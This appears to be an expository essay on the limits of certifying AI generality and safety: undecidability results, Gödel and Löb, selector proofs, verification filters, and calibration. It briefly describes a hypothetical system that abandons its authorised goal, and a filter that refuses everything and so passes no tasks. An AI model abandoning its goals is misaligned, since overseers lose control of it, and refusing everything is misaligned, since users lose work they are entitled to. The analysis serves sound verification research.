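A certifier can do the same for any finite family of computable tasks that end within a fixed time, even if the agent and the environment behave randomly. If they toss at most 20 coins between them, the certifier can run all 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 toss sequences and calculate the exact expected score. It can also check the other axioms, because a finite family has only finitely many pairs of tasks, practice sequences of a given length, and ways to replace tasks with other tasks. Theorem 7.1 is therefore false for simple cases such as the family of ten equally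 likely tasks used to show that the axioms are consistent.

Majumdar's proof that being an AGI is a semantic property also has a smaller gap. He counts two agents as equivalent if they would act the same way on each task taken alone. Two cooks could be equivalent in this sense on their first day, even if only one learns from experience and meets the transfer axiom. The proof needs a broader notion of behaviour that includes what an agent does after practice and with tools.

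### Infinitely many tasks

Some questions remain undecidable even for programs that always finish. Primitive recursive functions are those that a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start, so the program always finishes. *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions* (2016) notes that Rice's theorem is false for them. A certifier can decide whether such a function returns 5 for the input 0 by running its program once, but no certifier can decide for all of them whether the function ever returns 0, because it would have to try infinitely many inputs. *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (2015) characterises which properties are decidable for this class and other restricted classes, such as functions computable in polynomial time.

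Generality can be undecidable even for agents that finish every task. Suppose there are infinitely many tasks, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the right answer to each is "yes". For any program M, we can build an agent that runs M for n steps on task n, then answers "no" if M has finished and "yes" otherwise. This agent answers every task correctly exactly when M runs forever. A program that could decide for every agent whether it ever fails would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

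This agent needs a time limit that grows with n, but Majumdar's budget is a list of fixed limits. An agent limited to a million steps could never detect that M finishes after two million.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar construction for a system that runs forever. The system carries out one instruction of M at each step and switches from its authorised goal to another if M finishes. Every step takes a finite time, but the system keeps its goal forever only if M runs forever. No program can therefore decide for every system of this kind whether it will always keep its goal. Combining several such programs does not help, because together with a program that coordinates them they amount to a single program.

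### Allowing some failures

Majumdar's breadth axiom allows some failures, which makes certification much easier. Suppose task n has probability 2^(−n) and the definition allows failure 1 percent of the time. The first seven tasks have a total probability of 127/128, so all the rest together have less than 0.8 percent, which is below the 1 percent allowed.

If the agent that runs M fails a task, it also fails every later one. Its probability of failure is at most 0.78 percent if it passes the first seven tasks, and at least 1.56 percent if it fails any of them. The certifier can therefore decide which case holds by running those seven tasks, without knowing whether M ever finishes.

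For other agents, the certifier may have to run a few more tasks:

| Result | Probability of failure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Passes tasks 1 to 7 | At most 0.78% | Meets the limit |
| Fails any of tasks 1 to 6 | At least 1.56% | Exceeds the limit |
| Fails only task 7 among the first nine | 0.78% to 0.98% | Meets the limit |
| Fails only tasks 7 and 8 among the first nine | 1.17% to 1.37% | Exceeds the limit |
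| Fails only tasks 7 and 9 among the first nine | 0.98% to 1.17% | Not yet clear |

The certifier eventually reaches a verdict unless the probability of failure is exactly 1 percent. In binary, 1 percent is 0.0000001010001111…, so an agent has exactly this probability of failure if it fails task n whenever the nth digit after the point is 1 (tasks 7, 9, 13, 14, 15, 16 and so on). Suppose the agent also runs M for n steps on task n and fails if M has finished. Its probability of failure is then exactly 1 percent if M runs forever and higher if M finishes. So even with a tolerance, no certifier can be right about the breadth of every agent in the infinite family we get by varying M. Majumdar's conclusion holds here, although his proof does not establish it.

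The problem disappears if we accept either answer in a narrow range. Suppose a certifier must answer "yes" if the probabilities of the tasks an agent fails add up to at most 1 percent, and "no" if they add up to 1.1 percent or more, but may give either answer in between. All the tasks after the first ten have a combined probability of less than 0.1 percent. The certifier can therefore run the agent on the first ten and answer "yes" if the probabilities of the tasks it fails there add up to at most 1 percent, and "no" otherwise.

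The same reasoning works for average scores whenever the task distribution and the scores are computable. To calculate the average to within ε, a certifier lists tasks until their weights add up to at least 1 − ε/2, and then calculates the score on each to within ε/2. The omitted tasks and the errors in the scores each change the average by at most ε/2. If the average is 0.73 and the definition requires 0.7, ε = 0.01 is enough. In general, the certifier can keep reducing ε until the result is more than ε from the threshold, which eventually happens unless the average exactly equals the threshold.

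Scores are not always computable when tasks never end. If Li and colleagues' system scores 1 for keeping its goal forever and 0 otherwise, no program can calculate the score for every M. But if later steps count for less and less at a known rate, a certifier can again ignore all steps beyond some point.

### The cost of certainty

A check that always finishes may still take too long to be useful. Suppose there are a trillion equally likely tasks and the certifier can only run the agent on them. The certifier needs 990 billion passes to prove that the agent fails at most 1 percent of the time, which takes about 31,000 years at one task per second. Running the agent on a random sample of 299 tasks takes about five minutes, and passing all of them supports the same claim with 95 percent confidence.

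Melo and colleagues point out that an input of L bits has 2^L possible values. At 8 bits per character, there are more than 10²⁴⁰ possible prompts of 100 characters. An earlier version of their paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), suggests designing systems so that checking them takes closer to 2⁸⁰ steps than to 2^1,000,000. At a billion steps per second, 2⁸⁰ steps would still take about 38 million years.

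Studying the code can be much quicker than running it. A proof that a multiplication procedure is correct covers every pair of numbers at once. But finding the proof depends on the code having a structure that people or programs can reason about.

The certifier may also contain errors. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (Yampolskiy, 2016) describes an infinite regress in which every verifier must be checked by another. It cites estimates of 2.3 to 50 bugs per thousand lines of code, which would give a 200-line certifier between about half a bug and ten bugs on average. This is a good reason to keep certifiers short, but the problem is separate from undecidability, since even a program that checks ten sums can contain bugs.

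### Provable and decidable

A formal theory is a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems, and it is sound if all its theorems are true. According to Majumdar's Proposition 7.1, no sound theory has a formula for "x is an AGI" that it proves for exactly the agents that are AGIs.

To prove this, Majumdar assumes such a formula exists. For any agent, a program could then search for a proof that the agent is an AGI and, at the same time, for a proof that it is not. Majumdar says that this search would decide which agents are AGIs, contradicting Theorem 7.1.

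But the assumption guarantees a proof only when the agent is an AGI. If it is not, the theory may prove nothing either way, and then the search for a proof never ends. The halting problem is a counterexample to the argument. If a program finishes after 500 steps, a record of those steps proves that it finishes, and ordinary arithmetic can express this proof. Because arithmetic is sound, it never proves that a program finishes when it does not. Arithmetic can therefore prove "x finishes" for exactly the programs that finish, although the halting problem is undecidable.

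Majumdar confuses undecidability with unprovability. His conclusion is still right for some properties, such as never failing a task in the infinite family above. A single failure shows that an agent lacks this property. If a sound theory could prove "never fails" for every agent that has the property, a program could search for such a proof while running the tasks to look for a failure. One of the two searches would always succeed, so the program would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

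When the definition permits some failures, the result depends on whether the failure rate may equal the limit. If the rate must be below 1 percent, running enough tasks will eventually show that a qualifying agent qualifies, and a strong enough theory can turn this calculation into a proof. Majumdar's axioms allow the rate to equal the limit. The agent that fails exactly 1 percent of the time unless M finishes then qualifies only if M runs forever, and no sound theory can prove every true statement of this kind.

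Majumdar likens the proposition to Alfred Tarski's theorem that arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. But arithmetic can define both "x finishes" and "x runs forever", although it cannot prove "x runs forever" in every case where it is true.

### All finite systems at once

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no program can certify an AGI's safety infallibly, completely and quickly. He defines an AGI as a system that can run any program and modify itself without limit. His arguments about a system that does not change would also apply to generality.

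He uses Rice's theorem to conclude that any non-trivial safety property of an AGI with unlimited inputs is undecidable. But the theorem only shows that no single procedure can decide such a property for every program, so a system's ability to run any program does not make that system impossible to certify. For example, if we let a system run any program, but stop the program after one second and replace any output other than "yes" or "no" with "no", we know the system will never output anyone's phone number.

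For finite systems, Gumbau Mezquita uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 about finite structures, which are finite collections of objects with relations between them, such as towns connected by roads. "Every town has a road to another town" is true in some of these structures and false in others. Trakhtenbrot's theorem implies that no program can list all the statements of first-order logic, a standard formal language, that are true in every finite structure.

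The proof again uses the halting problem. For any program M, we can write a statement that describes a complete record of M's run, in which each step follows from the one before and the last step is a halt. A finite structure can fit this description only if M halts, so the statement's negation is true in every finite structure exactly when M runs forever. If a program could list every statement that is true in all finite structures, we could solve the halting problem by running that program alongside M and waiting until either M halted or the negation appeared on the list.

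Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no program can decide in general whether a safety property holds across all possible finite hardware. The agent with infinitely many tasks poses a similar problem, because a certifier can check each task but not all of them. As with the tasks, if each hardware configuration has a computable probability and the definition permits 1 percent failure, checking a finite number of configurations is enough to decide every case except exact ties.

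He concedes that a program can check any single finite system by exhaustive search, but says this can take too long. Deciding whether a fixed system meets an arbitrary specification is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as the planning problems with hidden states that have no known polynomial-time solution. He concludes from this and Trakhtenbrot's theorem that no verifier can be sound (it never approves an unsafe system), complete (it approves every safe one) and tractable (it runs in polynomial time) at the same time.

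If PSPACE-hard problems have no polynomial-time solution, the trilemma is plausible for a verifier that must handle every specification in a rich language. Gumbau Mezquita also claims that under this assumption some specifications have no sub-exponential solution. This does not follow, because some running times are slower than polynomial but faster than exponential. He accepts that many specifications are easier. For "passes these seven short tasks", a verifier can be sound, complete and tractable.

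### Agents that are easier to certify

Li and colleagues limit their undecidability theorem to procedures that always give a verdict. A certifier that may answer "don't know" can be right every time it gives a definite answer. Since one that always answers "don't know" also meets this standard, a certifier's usefulness depends on how many agents it can classify, although someone who wants to buy one agent needs a definite answer only about that agent.

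Designers can make such an answer more likely. Melo and colleagues propose building AI systems that always halt. An ordinary neural network already does, because it performs a fixed number of simple operations. A language model might produce text forever unless its output length is limited. If an agent calls the model in a loop, the loop needs a limit too. When the inputs also have a maximum length, there are only finitely many cases to check.

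Gumbau Mezquita replies that such a check covers only one finite system, whereas an AGI that modifies itself could take many other forms. This objection applies only after the agent has changed, so it does not undermine the check of the present agent.

Guaranteed halting is not enough to make other properties decidable, although in the 2024 version Melo and colleagues suggest that it is. The agent that runs M for n steps halts on every task, but no certifier can decide for every M whether the agent ever fails. Melo and colleagues' argument also needs the limit on input length.

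They recommend a filter because checking every input would take too long. A judge program examines each output and replaces any it rejects with an approved one. The system's final outputs then always follow the judge's rules, whatever the network produces. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is writing a judge that captures what people want.

A filter of this kind could guarantee that an agent meets Majumdar's limit on rule violations, but not that it is competent. If the filter replaced every answer with a refusal, the agent would break no rules, but it would also pass no tasks. Even a judge that recognises wrong answers may be unable to supply right ones. For example, a program can easily check a proposed factorisation of a large number by multiplying the factors, but finding the factors may be very hard.

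Melo and colleagues also propose assembling systems from parts with proven properties, using operations that preserve those properties, which could help with competence. Suppose one component provably passes every arithmetic task in a family, another passes every scheduling task, and a third always recognises which kind of task it has received. An agent that sends each task to the right component then passes both kinds, and a certifier can confirm this without running every task. The method works only for tasks on which someone can prove that a component succeeds.

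## Whether an agent can prove its own reliability

Majumdar also claims that no agent can certify its own generality. His Corollary 7.1 considers an agent with an internal procedure that reads any agent's code and reports whether that agent is an AGI. But he requires the procedure to be right about every admissible agent, which makes it a general certifier, so the corollary only repeats his Theorem 7.1. It doesn't rule out an agent that is right about itself and gives no verdict on others.

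A program can easily be right about a single agent. Either "I am an AGI" or "I am not an AGI" is true, so a program that always prints the true one is never wrong. But its output is less informative than a proof, because the program prints the same sentence without checking anything about the agent.

Some agents can prove their own reliability. A calculator with a proof-search program and a copy of its own code could find and print a proof that its multiplication method is correct. The proof would cover even pairs of numbers that nobody has tried, so it conflicts with Majumdar's claim that an agent can't certify properties that concern unseen tasks.

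The calculator's answers don't depend on its proofs. Suppose another agent answers questions about whole numbers by searching for proofs, and says "true" when it finds one. To prove that it never calls a false statement "true", it would have to prove that everything it can prove is true. Two theorems of mathematical logic show that it can't prove this.

### Gödel's and Löb's theorems

Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard formal theory of the whole numbers. We can give every formula and proof a code number, so PA can express statements about its own proofs. □P is the statement that PA proves P. A theory is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, such as 0 = 1.

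Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, implies that PA can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. *Theorems of Tarski's Undefinability and Godel's Second Incompleteness* (2015) outlines the classical proof, which uses a self-referential sentence and three conditions:

- If PA proves P, then PA also proves □P.
- PA proves that if □(P → Q) and □P, then □Q.
- PA proves that if □P, then □□P.

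The same ingredients give a more general theorem, due to Martin Löb. It states that if PA proves □P → P ("if I can prove P, then P is true"), then PA proves P itself. The proof uses a sentence L that means "if PA proves this sentence, then P". Gödel showed how to construct such sentences. Assume that PA proves □P → P. Then PA also proves each of the following:

1. L ↔ (□L → P), because this is what L means.
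2. □L → □(□L → P), by applying the first two conditions to step 1.
3. □L → (□□L → □P), by applying the second condition to step 2.
4. □L → □□L, by the third condition.
5. □L → □P, from steps 3 and 4.
6. □L → P, from step 5 and the assumption.
7. L, because step 6 is what L means.
8. □L, by the first condition, since PA has just proved L.
9. P, from steps 6 and 8.

Gödel's theorem follows from Löb's theorem if we let P be "0 = 1". The statement □P → P then means that PA doesn't prove 0 = 1, or equivalently that PA is consistent. If PA proves this statement, then by Löb's theorem it also proves 0 = 1, so it is inconsistent.

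Computers have checked proofs of Gödel's theorems. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) cites earlier work of this kind by Lawrence Paulson and Russell O'Connor. The theorems apply to any theory that includes enough arithmetic, satisfies the three conditions and has axioms that a program can list. They therefore apply to an agent that reasons by fixed rules in such a theory.

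Löb's theorem implies that Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove "if PA proves this statement, then it is true" only for statements that PA can prove anyway. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. PA can prove "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" only if it can also prove the conjecture. A consistent reasoner of this strength therefore can't prove "whatever I prove is true" as a general principle about its own proofs.

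The reasoner can still accept any particular proof. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) credits Gödel with noticing that PA proves "if this text is a proof of P, then P" for every specific text. If the text is a proof of P, then PA proves P, and if it isn't, PA proves that it isn't. The conditional follows in both cases. But these separate results don't amount to a proof that everything PA proves is true.

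A stronger theory can prove that PA as a whole is consistent. If we add "PA is consistent" to PA as an axiom, the new theory proves this in one line, but it can't prove its own consistency. Adding the new theory's consistency as a further axiom gives a third theory with the same problem.

### A safe and trusted system

In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) apply this kind of self-reference to AI systems. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, although it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume it is safe, because of proofs, tests or both. It is an AGI if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. They prove that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at the same time.

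The main example is judging whether a program is "well-behaved", meaning that it always finishes. Suppose a system A always gives an answer, and gives the same answer each time it is given the same program. As in Turing's proof about the halting problem, we can write a program that runs A on its own code. The program loops forever if A's answer is "well-behaved" and stops otherwise.

If A output "well-behaved", that answer would be wrong, so a safe A never outputs it. The program therefore stops. Anyone who assumes that A is safe can use this argument to prove that the program is well-behaved, but A can't give that answer.

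A more complicated program covers systems that may run forever or answer at random. It takes as input another program and a supposed record of A's run on that program. If the record is genuine and ends with the output "well-behaved", the new program runs the other program on the same input and returns a different result. Otherwise it returns 0. If A is safe, the new program always finishes, because it runs only programs that are well-behaved.

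If A called this new program well-behaved, we could run the program on its own code and the record of A's verdict. It would then have to return something different from what it returns, which is impossible. Panigrahy and Sharan state this step for any A, but it holds only if A is safe. If A's verdict were false, the program could call itself forever and never return. The theorem still holds because it assumes that A is safe.

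The argument also limits what A can prove about itself. Suppose A announces everything it can prove about which programs finish. If A could prove its own safety, it could follow the human's argument to prove that the program is well-behaved, and it would then announce that result. But a safe system can't announce that result. So a safe system that announces everything it proves and can follow a short argument can't prove that it is safe.

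A more cautious system can avoid this problem. Suppose A outputs "well-behaved" only for programs that contain no loops and call no other programs, and "don't know" for all others. PA can prove that this A is safe. The first program above contains a loop, so A outputs "don't know" and the program stops. PA can prove this too. An agent could use A to answer questions and PA to reason about A, as long as it didn't treat its proofs as further answers. If it did, someone could write a new program that used the proofs as well as A's outputs.

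### Limited time and uncertain answers

Panigrahy and Sharan also consider questions that any system could settle by waiting. In this version, the program asks A whether the program will still be running after a million steps, then stops if A says yes and loops forever otherwise. If the rest of the program takes 100 steps and A says yes after 500,000, the program stops at step 500,100 and A is wrong.

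A safe system can therefore answer yes only after nearly a million steps. Someone who trusts A can reach the same conclusion with a short argument. Panigrahy and Sharan turn this into a problem about routes through a network by treating each state of the program as a point and each step as a link. For a network with a million points, A needs almost a million steps to establish that one point can't be reached from another, although a short proof exists.

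Proofs of limited length behave similarly. An example is the sentence "PA has no proof of this sentence with fewer than a million symbols". If PA is consistent, the sentence is true, and PA can prove it by checking every shorter text. That proof must have at least a million symbols, but assuming that PA is consistent allows a proof of about a page. Without the length limit, the corresponding sentence has no proof in PA at all.

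Another version allows A to give probabilistic answers. If A outputs "halts" with probability p, the program must halt with a probability within 0.25 of p. The same rule applies to "does not halt". The program runs A on the program's own code many times to estimate how often A outputs "halts". It loops forever if the estimated rate is above one half and halts if it is below.

| How often A says "halts" | Chance that the program halts | Difference |
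|---|---|---|
| 80% | At most 1% | At least 79 points |
| 50% | At most 10% | At least 40 points |
| 30% | At least 99% | At least 69 points |
| Never | At least 99% | The rule doesn't apply |

A can therefore meet the requirement only if it never answers "halts", although the program halts with probability at least 99 percent. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that A must always abstain, but their proof doesn't show this, because A could answer "does not halt" 20 percent of the time and stay within the permitted error. This gap doesn't affect their main point, because A still never gives the right answer.

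This requirement is much stricter than Majumdar's calibration axiom. That axiom compares an agent's confidence with its success on average over many tasks, so an agent can meet it even if it misjudges one very rare program. Panigrahy and Sharan require a good estimate for every program, including one designed to make the estimate wrong.

### How much the result rules out

A system is not an AGI under Panigrahy and Sharan's definition if there is even one problem that a human can provably solve and the system can't. People fail this test too, as we can see by supposing that Alice always responds to questions about programs and is never wrong. We can write a program that asks Alice whether it will finish, and loops forever if she says yes. Alice can't say yes without being wrong, so the program stops, and Bob can prove this if he trusts her. Alice is therefore not an AGI, although she may be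 better than Bob at every other problem.

The definition also makes a system's status as an AGI depend on what people believe about it. While people doubt that A is safe, they can't use Panigrahy and Sharan's argument to prove that the more complicated program always finishes. Once they accept that A is safe, they can prove this and A can't, so A is no longer an AGI, even though its code hasn't changed.

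The human's advantage comes from assuming that A is safe. If we add this assumption to A as an axiom, the new system can solve the problem built around A. Panigrahy and Sharan correctly reply that someone can then build a new problem around the new system, but the human must also assume each time that the new system is safe. If that assumption is false, the human's conclusion may be false too.

Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They suggest, more speculatively, that programs may well call on general-purpose systems in practice. Plenty of software already calls a language model, but the proof needs a program that queries the model about the program's own behaviour and then does the opposite of what the model predicts. A model would lose little of its usefulness by answering "don't know" about such programs.

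John Lucas in 1961 and Roger Penrose in 1989 used Gödel's work to argue that human mathematical insight goes beyond what any machine can do. For any consistent theory of the right kind, Gödel constructed a true sentence that the theory can't prove. Lucas and Penrose argued that humans can see that these sentences are true.

The standard reply is that we must know that a theory is consistent before we can see that its Gödel sentence is true. A machine can also prove that if the theory is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. To do better than a machine that reasons exactly as they do, humans would have to know that their own reasoning is consistent, and they have no proof of that. Panigrahy and Sharan mention this objection and say they don't claim that human reasoning is superior to every machine's. Their theorem explicitly relies on the assumption of trust that Lucas and Penrose need but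 can't justify.

### Giving up some strength

Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to sufficiently weak theories, and some of them can prove their own consistency. Dan Willard has studied such theories for decades, and *On How the Introducing of a New θ Function Symbol* (2016) lists his papers on "self-verifying" axiom systems going back to 1993.

These theories can't prove that multiplication is total, meaning that every two whole numbers have a product, though they can still prove that 12 × 34 = 408. *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011) explains that two of these exceptions to Gödel's theorem no longer hold if we add the assumption that multiplication is total. The exceptions also concern a restricted method of proof, semantic tableaux, so "consistent" means only that this method never leads to a contradiction. Another of Willard's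 theories can prove that a version of computers' floating-point multiplication is total, but that operation differs from multiplying whole numbers.

Multiplication makes numbers grow much faster than addition. Starting from 2, ten doublings give 2,048, while ten squarings give a number with 309 digits. Proofs about proofs need large code numbers, which may explain why such a basic fact about multiplication could matter.

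A calculator that reasoned in one of Willard's theories could prove that its reasoning is consistent in this restricted sense. But it couldn't prove that its method of multiplication gives an answer for every pair of numbers, which seems more important for a calculator. Such a proof would show that multiplication is total, which Willard's theories can't prove.

An agent can also keep all of PA and use only part of it to act. PA has infinitely many axioms because it has a separate induction axiom for each formula. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, cites Andrzej Mostowski's theorem that PA proves the consistency of any theory made from finitely many of PA's axioms. PA can also prove, for any given statement, that if such a theory proves the statement, the statement is true.

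Suppose an agent acts only on proofs from the first thousand axioms of PA, but uses all of PA to reason about itself. It can then prove that the mathematical claims it acts on are true. But it can't prove that the rest of PA, which it relied on for this proof, is sound. An engineer who checks a bridge with a more powerful theory than the builders used is in a similar position, and we usually find the check worthwhile.

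### One derivation at a time

Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, rejects the usual conclusion that PA can't prove its own consistency. In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024), he accepts Gödel's theorem but denies that the formula in it expresses what the mathematician David Hilbert meant by consistency. Artemov reads Hilbert as treating consistency as a series of separate claims, one for each derivation, that the derivation doesn't lead to a contradiction.

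Artemov proves the claims with what he calls a selector, a program that takes any derivation in PA and writes a proof that the derivation contains no contradiction. Its method has four steps:

1. Find the most complex formula in the derivation. PA has no definition of truth for all its formulas, but it has one for all formulas up to any fixed level of complexity.
2. Prove that every formula in the derivation is true by the definition for that level.
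3. Prove that 0 = 1 is false by the same definition.
4. Conclude that 0 = 1 doesn't appear in the derivation.

PA can prove that this program always produces a valid proof. In symbols, with s(x) for the proof that the program writes about derivation x, PA proves

∀x [s(x) is a proof of "x does not derive 0 = 1"].

Gödel's theorem still prevents PA from proving

∀x [x does not derive 0 = 1].

To get from one to the other, PA would have to prove that what it proves is true, and by Löb's theorem it can't do that in general.

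Artemov argues that the second formula is too strong. PA's axioms are true of the ordinary whole numbers, but also of some structures that contain additional "non-standard" numbers, larger than every ordinary one. In some of these structures, a non-standard number counts as the code of a derivation of 0 = 1. A real derivation has finitely many lines, so no non-standard number corresponds to one, and Artemov therefore considers such codes irrelevant to consistency.

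He also points out that mathematicians use selectors all the time. For example, the usual proof that every formula of PA implies its double negation shows how to derive the implication for any given formula. If this doesn't count as a proof in PA, then PA doesn't prove the law. The comparison is only partly fair, because PA has no single sentence that states this law for all formulas, but it does have one that states its consistency, which it fails to prove.

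Logicians began to dispute Artemov's argument soon after its first version, *The Provability of Consistency* (2019), appeared. *Provability of Consistency*, a message to the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, objected that he had supplied only a pattern for proofs, which was nothing new. Every derivation in PA uses induction only up to some level of complexity, and logicians already knew that PA proves the consistency of each level. Chow (2019), in *Forward*, also thought such results had long been known, and recalled that Michael Detlefsen had argued for a similar conclusion.

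Another message, *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, called the notion very weak and compared it with a device of the logician J. Barkley Rosser, which counts a proof only if no earlier proof establishes the opposite. Many theories can prove their own consistency in Rosser's sense, but this is because he changed what counts as a proof.

Artemov replied that the criticism in the message applied to a different notion, which he had also rejected in his paper. That notion requires PA to prove that a suitable proof exists for each derivation, but not to name a program that finds it. Heck (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, answered that Artemov's only objection to it in the paper was that the argument assumed PA to be sound. The difference looks small given Gadsby's later observation that whenever PA proves that a suitable proof exists in each case, it can also prove that some particular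 program finds one.

### What a selector proof is worth

Artemov describes a much simpler program that also meets the formal definition of a selector. It checks whether the given derivation leads to 0 = 1. If it doesn't, the program writes out the check as a proof that the derivation contains no contradiction. If it does, the program uses the contradiction to "prove" the same thing, since anything follows from a contradiction. PA can prove that this program always produces a formally valid proof.

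Artemov calls the result a fake proof of consistency and says a real one must also rest on a sound informal argument. He notes that the traditional approach needs informal judgement too, to decide which formula expresses consistency. This reasonably answers the charge that his approach is unusually informal, but it means the formal result alone does very little to establish consistency. If PA were inconsistent, his preferred program would also write a valid PA proof that a derivation of 0 = 1 contains no contradiction. One step of that proof would rely on the formulas in the derivation, including 0 = 1.

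Gadsby takes no side in the dispute, but a result he credits to the logician Aleksandar Ignjatović shows how little the formal statement requires. A theory T can prove another theory W consistent by a selector exactly when T proves "if T is consistent, then W is consistent". When W is T itself, this becomes "if T is consistent, then T is consistent", which every theory can prove.

The method is more informative when the two theories differ. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently noticed that PA can't use a selector to prove the consistency of PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent". It can do so for some theories stronger than PA but weaker than this one. Harald Grobner's *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2026) places the boundary between two ways of covering all derivations, instead of between provable and unprovable consistency.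 This describes the mathematics well but leaves open which of the two ways should be called a "proof of consistency".

Artemov claims that his result removes a supposed logical barrier to self-verifying AI and undermines the Lucas–Penrose argument. The standard reply to Lucas and Penrose works without his result. Whether his claim about AI holds depends on what the agent needs. An agent that has finished a derivation can use the selector to write a proof about it, but that proof is only as trustworthy as PA, and Artemov wrote in 2024 that the value of such a proof depends on how much we trust the theory. To rely on all the proofs it may find in future, an agent needs the general principle that whatever it proves is true, which a selector doesn't supply.

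### Consistent but wrong

Even an undisputed proof of consistency would not show that a theory's theorems are true. Suppose we add the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA. If PA is consistent, the new theory is consistent too, because otherwise PA could prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. But the new theory then proves the false statement that PA is inconsistent.

Proofs about the physical world need further premises about that world. Suppose a robot assumes that its sensor always detects whether a door is open, and proves from this that it will never drive into a closed door. If dirt covers the sensor, the robot may hit the door even though its proof is valid. Yampolskiy collects similar warnings about software, including that a program "proven correct" may still fail to do what its owner intends. He adds that hardware can fail, and that an error in a self-verifying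 program could cause it to certify itself wrongly.

A claim of generality in Majumdar's sense also needs a premise about the task distribution. Even if an agent proves that it fails at most 5 percent of tasks in a given distribution, it has to estimate the actual distribution from experience, and the estimate may be wrong.

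## Calibrated confidence in place of proof

An agent that can't prove its own reliability can still state how confident it is of completing each task, and others can compare those statements with the results. The agent is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate at every level, so that it completes about 70 percent of the tasks on which it states 70 percent confidence. Majumdar's calibration axiom requires this, within a tolerance that the definer chooses.

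### What calibration leaves out

Majumdar intends the axiom to exclude agents that are systematically overconfident or underconfident. It doesn't require an agent to predict which tasks it will fail. An agent that passes 95 percent of its tasks and always states 95 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, and it can also satisfy the breadth axiom, which normally excludes agents that fail too often. It still fails about 50 tasks in every 1,000, and its stated confidence doesn't help its owner choose which results to check.

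Foster and Hart (2023) compare two forecasters in a place where rainy and dry days alternate. One is always certain and always right, while the other gives a 50 percent chance of rain every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores differ. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, with rain counting as 1 and no rain as 0, so lower scores are better.

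The Brier score is the sum of two parts. The calibration score measures how far each forecast is from the share of rainy days that followed it. The refinement score measures how mixed the results are among days with the same forecast. Two more forecasters show how the parts can come apart:

| Forecast for rainy days | Forecast for dry days | Calibration | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
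| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0% | 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The forecaster who gives 90 and 10 percent would fail a strict calibration test, but is far more useful than the one who always gives 50 percent. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart therefore recommend the Brier score for identifying expertise.

Majumdar's wording lets the calibration axiom, like the breadth axiom, count a task as a success whenever the agent's expected score reaches the pass mark. With a pass mark of 0.7, an agent that has an 80 percent chance of completing each task counts as succeeding at all of them, so the axiom requires it to state about 100 percent confidence. If it states 80 percent, the real chance that its next attempt will work, it violates the axiom unless the tolerance is at least 20 percentage points. People who depend on the next attempt need the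 80 percent figure, so the axiom would be more useful if it counted single attempts.

### Why a Bayesian expects to be calibrated

A Bayesian forecaster starts with a probability for every possible course of events and updates those probabilities as results come in. Dawid (1982) proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that such a forecaster must be certain of being calibrated in the long run if each result arrives before the next forecast.

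The theorem applies to any way of selecting days that uses only information available beforehand. We can select Mondays, days after rain, or days with a forecast near 30 percent. If we select infinitely many days, the forecaster gives probability 1 that the difference between the share of rainy days and the average forecast will approach zero. We can't select days by whether it rained, because if we selected only dry days, the share of rainy days would be 0 regardless of the forecasts.

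The proof uses each day's error, which is the result (1 or 0) minus the forecast. The forecast is the forecaster's expectation of the result, so the forecaster expects an error of 0 on average, whatever has happened before. This makes the errors uncorrelated, so their average over n days has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n), or 0.005 for 10,000 days.

All these probabilities are the forecaster's own. In a comment published with the paper, Joseph Kadane imagines someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. These beliefs are coherent, and anyone who holds them is certain of being calibrated, but they will soon turn out to be wrong. Dawid can promise real calibration only if the forecaster considers a range of models that includes the true one and the data can identify it.

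Dawid found his own result troubling. Suppose that each day a forecaster names a temperature that the forecaster considers the next day's maximum equally likely to be above or below. By the forecaster's own probabilities, the chance that the maximum is above it on at least 80 of the first 100 days is about one in two billion. If this happens, a coherent forecaster must still put it down to chance and be certain of calibration in the long run. Correcting for the past bias would be incoherent, because each forecast already took all earlier results into account.

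Dawid concluded that we should treat our own probabilities as tentatively as a medical diagnosis program, which its users would repair or discard if its predictions kept failing. Kadane objected that the forecaster has already decided how to respond to every possible result, so it is unclear why a bad run should change anything. He added that no finite run contradicts a claim about an infinite one. Dawid conceded that a repaired forecaster might do no better. His advice still seems right for AI agents, since their designers can rarely be sure that an agent's initial beliefs include anything close to the truth.

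### An adversary with a snow machine

Dawid doubted that any coherent forecaster could be calibrated no matter what happened, but he left the question open. Oakes (1985) showed in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none can. In his proof, the chance of rain depends on the forecast but differs from it. For example, if rain falls with probability 80 percent whenever the forecast is 30 percent, it will rain on about 80 percent of those days.

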